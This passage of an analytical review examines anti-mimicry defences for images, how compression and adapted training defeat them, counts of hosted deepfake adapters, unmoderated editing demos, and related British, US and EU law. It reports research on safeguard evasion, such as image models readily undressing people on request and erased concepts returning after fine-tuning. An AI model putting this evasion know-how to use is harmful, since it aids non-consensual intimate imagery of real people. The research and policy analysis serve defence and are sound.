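| All protected, then slightly blurred | 0.42 | 48% |
| All protected, then moderately compressed | 0.56 | 11% |
| Three protected, one clean | 0.43 | 50% |
| Two protected, two clean | 0.53 | 29% |
| One protected, three clean | 0.61 | 8% |
| All clean | 0.63 | 7% |

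Moderate compression removed about three quarters of the protection, as measured by identity match. Le and colleagues still call the defence reasonably robust, because the generated pictures scored badly on image quality. But compression alone can make a model produce poor pictures, and the researchers did not test compressed photographs without protection.

Xu and colleagues' compression and resizing results have the same problem, since they compare image quality instead of likeness. On their scale, where a higher score means worse pictures, resizing reduced their defence's score from 31.82 to 27.88, while unprotected photographs scored 21.32, so most of the protection seems to survive. However, blurring raised an older defence's score from 24.02 to 29.62, though it is unlikely to have strengthened that protection. Jia and colleagues tested DLADiff with other fine-tuning methods and another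 model version, but not with compression or resizing.

Glaze seems to hold up better. Artists still judged it successful in more than 87% of ratings after compression or added noise, and in more than 85% when the imitator also tried to restore the picture quality. These ratings count an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, which makes sense if the artist is worried about losing commissions, but again some of the damage may come from the processing rather than from Glaze.

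Glaze also scored 87.2% when the artist had protected only a quarter of the training pictures, whereas Anti-DreamBooth was almost useless at that proportion. Shan and colleagues argue that even a small shift in style can produce an incoherent mixture that no longer passes for the artist's work. Faces may be harder to protect, because a few clean photographs clearly show what the person looks like. But the two tests measure success so differently that this may explain part of the gap.

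### When the learner adapts

Protection can also fail when someone trains in an unexpected way. Anti-DreamBooth does fairly well when the training differs only slightly from what the defender expected. Changes computed with Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked on version 2.1, with an identity match of 0.31. They also worked against textual inversion, which learns only a word vector, reducing the match from 0.50 to 0.12.

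Protective pixel changes face a harder test when the person training the model has studied how they work. In July 2025, Styborski and colleagues examined where these changes act during textual inversion. They found that the changes mainly affect training at low and medium noise levels. When a picture is almost pure noise, the model can predict the noise nearly perfectly, so a defender can do little to raise the error. The changes also draw learning away from the subject. Training on clean pictures reduces the error mostly on the object, but training on protected ones reduces it equally across the object and the background.

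Styborski and colleagues then tested six kinds of protection on a standard collection of subjects. Some raise the training error, as Anti-DreamBooth does, and others move the picture's encoding towards a decoy, as Glaze does. The scores below, averaged over the six protections, measure how closely the generated pictures resemble clean photographs of the subject.

| Training | Similarity to the subject |
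|---|---|
| Clean photographs, ordinary training | 0.46 |
| Protected photographs, ordinary training | 0.21 |
| Protected photographs after compression | 0.37 |
| Protected photographs, training adapted to the protection | 0.46 |

Compression alone recovered about two thirds of the lost similarity, and the adapted training recovered all of it. The adapted training scored between 0.44 and 0.47 against each kind of protection, so none of them worked against it. Three previously published countermeasures did far worse, with averages between 0.19 and 0.26. A defence can therefore look strong against every known countermeasure and still fail against a new one. These results are for objects learned through textual inversion, and might differ for faces learned through DreamBooth.

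### A posted picture can't be updated

People who want to copy a face or style can save a protected picture and wait for a better learning method. The owner can replace the picture on their own page, but can't change the copies others have already saved. Going by Jia and colleagues' single-photograph tests, someone who treated their portraits with Anti-DreamBooth in 2023 would have had almost no protection against the portrait systems tested in 2025.

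Older pictures are also a problem because, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge, an established artist's style can be imitated from work posted before Glaze existed. In their survey, over 40% of artists with work already online expected to add more than a quarter of their existing total each year. If they protected all the new work, about a fifth of their online work would be protected after one year. Protecting new work helps artists whose style keeps changing. But a person's face changes slowly, and a system that works from a single photograph needs only one unprotected picture, which could be an old one or one posted by a friend or stranger.

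Le and colleagues suggest that this gap would close if every social network applied the protection, with support from lawmakers. That could cover most new uploads, but it wouldn't protect photographs already in circulation.

The Glaze team describes its tool as "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and acknowledges two published attacks on it. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied to the first that their own tests had found several limitations in the removal method. The team said the second attack, from June 2024, had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, although it often damaged the artwork as well. The team released version 2.1 in response. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that such tools are "not future-proof."

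The Glaze team disagrees with critics who think that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compares Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and notes that artists can reprotect their pictures with an updated version. The comparison only partly works, because an update does nothing for copies that people have already saved, whereas a spam filter mostly needs to stop future email.

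The argument that protection makes imitation more work is stronger. Glaze's team keeps its code private to make tailored attacks harder, and sees the tool as a way to help artists until laws and regulations catch up. Many would-be imitators may give up after one bad result, especially if they can easily find unprotected pictures by other artists. None of these studies measured how often that happens, so the practical benefit is uncertain. The protection is still probably worth using for someone posting new work if they can accept the visible changes and don't post anything that would be unsafe if the protection failed.

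## Recorded misuse, model hosting and the law

People already train image models to depict celebrities and acquaintances without their permission, and researchers have counted some of the results. The counts mostly cover LoRA adapters and other files shared openly, often under the name of the person depicted, and exclude anything people make and keep private.

### What researchers have counted

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models on two hosting websites, Civitai and Hugging Face. By the end of 2024, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models on Civitai as "celebrity", and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four fifths of these models were LoRA adapters. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Some of the subjects were not well known, including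 one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families. They judged that 1,884 of the 10,191 on Civitai and 197 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face depicted an identifiable person. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the Civitai sample contained only adapters. About 96% of the models of identifiable people depicted women. Adapters of identifiable people made up 44.3% of Civitai uploads for the newer model family in December 2024.

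A model of a real person may not be meant for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% with more explicit terms. But Civitai forbade sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Their figures show how many models of real people were available, but not how many users made abusive images with them.

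The intent is clearer on forums where people gather to make sexual images of real people. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from one anonymous forum between June and November 2025 and found 156 LoRA adapters aimed at 141 female celebrities. They did not view any images. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for ones that would let users generate images themselves, and adapters were requested most often.

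The researchers could identify answers to only 62 of 17,702 requests for finished pictures, although they relied on the forum's reply links and would have missed pictures posted without one. Some users learned to make images instead. Of 71 named users who moved from other roles to posting images, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught or shared resources. These 71 users may not be typical, since more than 95% of posts were anonymous, and those interactions may not have caused the change.

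Counting adapters probably underestimates the harm to private people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied the same website and found that non-celebrities made up 55.78% of targets. It argues that earlier research overlooked them because there are many separate targets, their images circulate less widely, and they get less public attention. In Medeiros and colleagues' data, requests about celebrities outnumbered those about private individuals 6,098 to 190. But Medeiros and colleagues could judge the target only from the text, which may contain little information about a private person. They also cite reports of students using AI tools to make sexual images of classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims.

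### Image editors that need no fine-tuning

Hugging Face also hosts demos called Spaces, which let anyone run a model in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested nine models used in highly ranked image-editing demos. They gave each model a picture of an AI-generated person and one short request to undress that person, without trying to get around any safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied.

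The researchers also had a language model read the source code of popular demos that produce images or video. About 3% of the demos had code to check the output, and none had code to check the user's prompt or picture, though the language model may have made mistakes. Seven of the nine models failed on a direct request, which is a small sample but enough to show that the problem was not confined to obscure demos.

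Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing demos for a week to find out what people ask for. The demos recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases, and minors in 6.7% of all sexual requests. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of submissions, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people were real.

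Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their demos for sexual content. That claim is too strong because they deliberately recorded no information about users. A few people could have sent many different requests, and someone who got an error message may have tried again with new wording. The experiment shows that people commonly try to use such demos for abuse, but it can't show what share of Hugging Face's users do so.

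These findings add a case to the threat model for released models, because a person using one of these demos needs only a photograph and a one-sentence prompt. Defences built against fine-tuning may do little to stop this misuse, or the misuse of other methods that work from a reference photograph.

Concept erasure could help here, even if it fails against relearning. The person who runs the demo controls the model, so a visitor can't train an erased concept back into it. But erasure would have to hold up when the model edits existing pictures. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, cite earlier work in which inpainting, or filling in part of a picture, brought back nudity that a model had supposedly unlearned. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery, and CSAM for child sexual abuse material.)

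### What the hosts say and do

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it depicts, and all sexual content involving minors. When Hawkins and colleagues examined the policy, it also forbade publishing other content without the consent of the people represented. At that time, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, provided that the example images on the model's page were acceptable. In May 2025, Civitai removed all models of real people.

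Enforcement has been uneven. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one Hugging Face account was offering more than a dozen adapters explicitly meant for making sexual images of political figures. None had an age restriction. Investigations the year before had found hundreds of similar adapters aimed at female celebrities, and Hugging Face had removed some of them. Most of the accounts from Transformer's earlier investigation still appeared to exist, although some or all of their content was gone. Hugging Face did not reply to Transformer before publication.

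Hugging Face did respond to questions about the image-editing demos. Senator Margaret Hassan's letter of 30 July 2026 (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites its answers from a WIRED report. The company acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had tried to do either, what had prevented it, and how people could report a tool used to make intimate images of them. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission and two national bodies.

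Hugging Face's answer is easier to accept for downloaded models than for its demos. The company can't see what a model does on someone else's computer, but the demos run on its own service. Many developers wrote the demos' code and handle prompts and pictures differently, so a single filter might not fit them all, but a host could still test each demo before listing it. The project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype, announced on 5 August, that automatically finds demos able to make intimate images. This shows some screening is feasible, though the page gives no error rate. Bouchaud told IBTimes UK in *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, "No safeguards at all are being implemented at a platform level."

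### Checking uploads and removing models

A host can remove a model, ban the uploader, or hide the model from search results. Hiding a model makes it harder to find, but anyone with a direct link can still download it. Checking files as people upload them could prevent the first download. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse material.

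Names and descriptions are a weak basis for screening uploaded models because uploaders can change them. Technical records inside the files don't help much either. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) collected 63,288 adapters from one host and found detailed training records in fewer than a quarter. It therefore argues for examining the weights.

Mai and colleagues describe two ways to check a model without generating illegal pictures. The first feeds random noise through the model with the adapter attached and classifies the adapter from the network's responses. The second measures how well a model reconstructs pictures of things it isn't expected to draw. An unusually low error suggests that someone has specialised the model for such pictures. Both methods test for kinds of content, such as sexual images. Finding out whether an adapter depicts a particular person is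 harder, especially if the host doesn't know whom to look for.

The simplest way for a victim to check a suspected adapter would be to generate pictures from it and compare them with a photograph, but this could create new intimate images of the victim. Researchers cited by Mai and colleagues have partly reconstructed training pictures of a person from an adapter's weights alone. A host might eventually be able to match a victim's photograph against the weights, but no such method is ready for routine use.

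Removing a model from a website doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Social media platforms can recognise a known image by its perceptual hash, a compact fingerprint that stays similar when the image is slightly changed. Mai and colleagues say no equivalent exists for models that target a particular person. A host may therefore not recognise an adapter that someone has slightly altered and uploaded again.

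People can also move to other sites. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in forum posts about adapters and other resources in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's removals in May may have pushed people there. Their data begins on 9 June, so they couldn't compare posting before and after the removals. Even if many people moved, removal may still reduce casual use, because finding a file on a forum takes more effort than searching a large public website.

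### The law in Britain and the United States

Laws on abusive images generally cover making, possessing or sharing the images, whereas adapters and models are tools for making them. The table compares the main rules in England and Wales, which share one system of criminal law, as described by Mai and colleagues in November 2026.

| Activity | England and Wales | US federal law | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
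| Making an intimate image of an adult without consent | Offence | No offence | Offence in some states |
| Sharing such an image | Offence | Offence | Offence |
| Making or sharing synthetic child abuse images | Offence | Offence if obscene or if they depict an identifiable child | Offence in most states |
| Making or supplying a tool for abusive images | Offences in a 2026 Act | No offence | Offence in some states |
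| Testing models for such images | Defence enacted but not yet operating | No exemption | No exemption |

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates offences covering tools that generate child abuse images and tools that generate intimate images. It became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets, but ministers bring much of it into force in stages. Transformer reported in June that the legislation against distributing tools was still awaiting implementation. In July, the law firm DWF said that a first group of the Act's provisions had taken effect, but not the whole Act. DWF separately listed reforms on intimate image abuse among the changes awaiting further enactment. In November, Mai and colleagues described the tool offences as part of the law but gave no date on which they took effect. Anyone relying on these offences in December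 2026 would need to check the commencement regulations to confirm that they are in force.

The British offences depend on intent, so they cover a program only if someone produced it to make abusive images. A general-purpose model would fall outside them even if its safeguards were easy to remove. An adapter advertised for sexual images of a named person would much more clearly be covered. Prosecutors may have more difficulty with an adapter that has an innocent label and no accompanying prompts or pictures, and there are no earlier prosecutions to guide them. Britain also makes it a crime to possess instructions for producing child abuse images, but it has no matching offence covering instructions for intimate images of adults.

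The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including synthetic ones, but doesn't cover making or possessing them. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. These duties concern images, so the Act doesn't give victims an obvious way to have an adapter removed. Medeiros and colleagues point out that people who teach others to make the images, or who supply the tools, can escape liability under it. Forum users knew this, and many dismissed the law as no threat.

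In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that purely synthetic child abuse images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a federal ban on obscene depictions.

Some states also regulate tools, but they define them differently. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child abuse images, and its law also covers intimate images. The word "sole" could leave a large loophole for developers who can show another purpose. Tennessee covers tools designed for creating child abuse images. Minnesota prohibits the owner of a website, software or service from letting users undress an identifiable person in a picture, whatever the service's purpose, but exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill to use. A browser demo that needs only a short request seems to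 fall under Minnesota's rule, but an adapter that the user must install and combine with a model might qualify for the exemption.

Prosecutors could also try to treat a model as an image. Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an illegal picture as equivalent to the picture. That reasoning fits a compressed file, which stores particular pictures, but a model's weights store a way of generating pictures, and it is usually unclear whether anyone could recover a particular training picture from them. Mai and colleagues cite a test that covered 350,000 of one model's most duplicated training examples and found only 109 near copies. Adapters trained on a few pictures may memorise more of them, but researchers have studied this less.

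Intent is also hard to assess when someone combines several tools that are each harmless alone. Together the tools can act as an abusive generator, even if no single file counts as one. Mai and colleagues suggest measuring how much each tool adds to what the others could already do, but there is no established method for this.

### How far the EU ban reaches

In early 2026, a chatbot that produced sexualised pictures of real people caused public anger. Ornelas (2026), in *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards*, says this backlash led the EU to include its ban in the AI Omnibus, a package that amends the AI Act. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applies from 2 December, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

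According to Bouchaud and Semenzin's summary, the ban covers AI systems on the EU market that are designed to create sexual or intimate images without consent, or child abuse material, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The safeguards rule goes further than the British offences, because a general-purpose image editor could violate it even if its developer never intended abuse.

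How the ban applies to released models is less clear. It seems to cover a public demo, which is a working system. An adapter does nothing by itself, and Bouchaud and Semenzin's summary doesn't settle whether it counts as a system. It is also unclear what "reasonable safeguards" means. If a removable filter is enough, a developer could comply without protecting the downloaded model. Current erasure and immunization methods may not meet the standard if the safeguard has to survive fine-tuning.

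An earlier EU directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexually explicit material of a person without consent and then making it available to the public. It leaves private creation to national law, although the ban on AI systems is also meant to apply to users who create such images.

### Why developers can't run the obvious test

Testing whether a model can relearn child abuse material by fine-tuning it on such material would mean possessing illegal images for training and producing more during the test, and good intentions don't make that lawful. Even a test that only prompts the model could produce an illegal image if the safeguard fails.

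Section 111 of the British Act is meant to solve part of this problem by letting the government authorise organisations to test, without committing an offence, whether an AI system can produce child abuse or intimate images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers will grant this power through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues reported that the defence was not yet operating. The regulations will also matter for relearning tests, because permission to generate images may not cover training on illegal ones.

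The United States has no comparable exemption in federal or state law. A developer there can't avoid the problem by keeping the pictures private or deleting them after the test.

The restriction is narrower for intimate images of adults. The offence requires a real person who hasn't consented, so a developer can study adult nudity using images of consenting or fictional adults, and separately test whether a model learns a consenting person's face.

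For child abuse material, researchers have to use lawful proxies, such as adult nudity, painters' styles and ordinary objects. Mai and colleagues list the reliability of these proxies as an open problem. It is doubtful because results differ greatly even between lawful concepts. In *Unstable Unlearning*, fine-tuning on other subjects brought back celebrities erased with ESD far more often than Iron Man. A developer who had tested only Iron Man would have badly overestimated how well the celebrities were suppressed. Testing many proxies would reduce this risk but wouldn't show how the illegal concept itself behaves.

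The outside tests that Black Forest Labs commissioned for FLUX.2 used only prompts, so they didn't show whether suppressed concepts would return after fine-tuning. A developer could test this by fine-tuning its model on a range of lawful concepts it had suppressed, and publish how much training each one needed to return.
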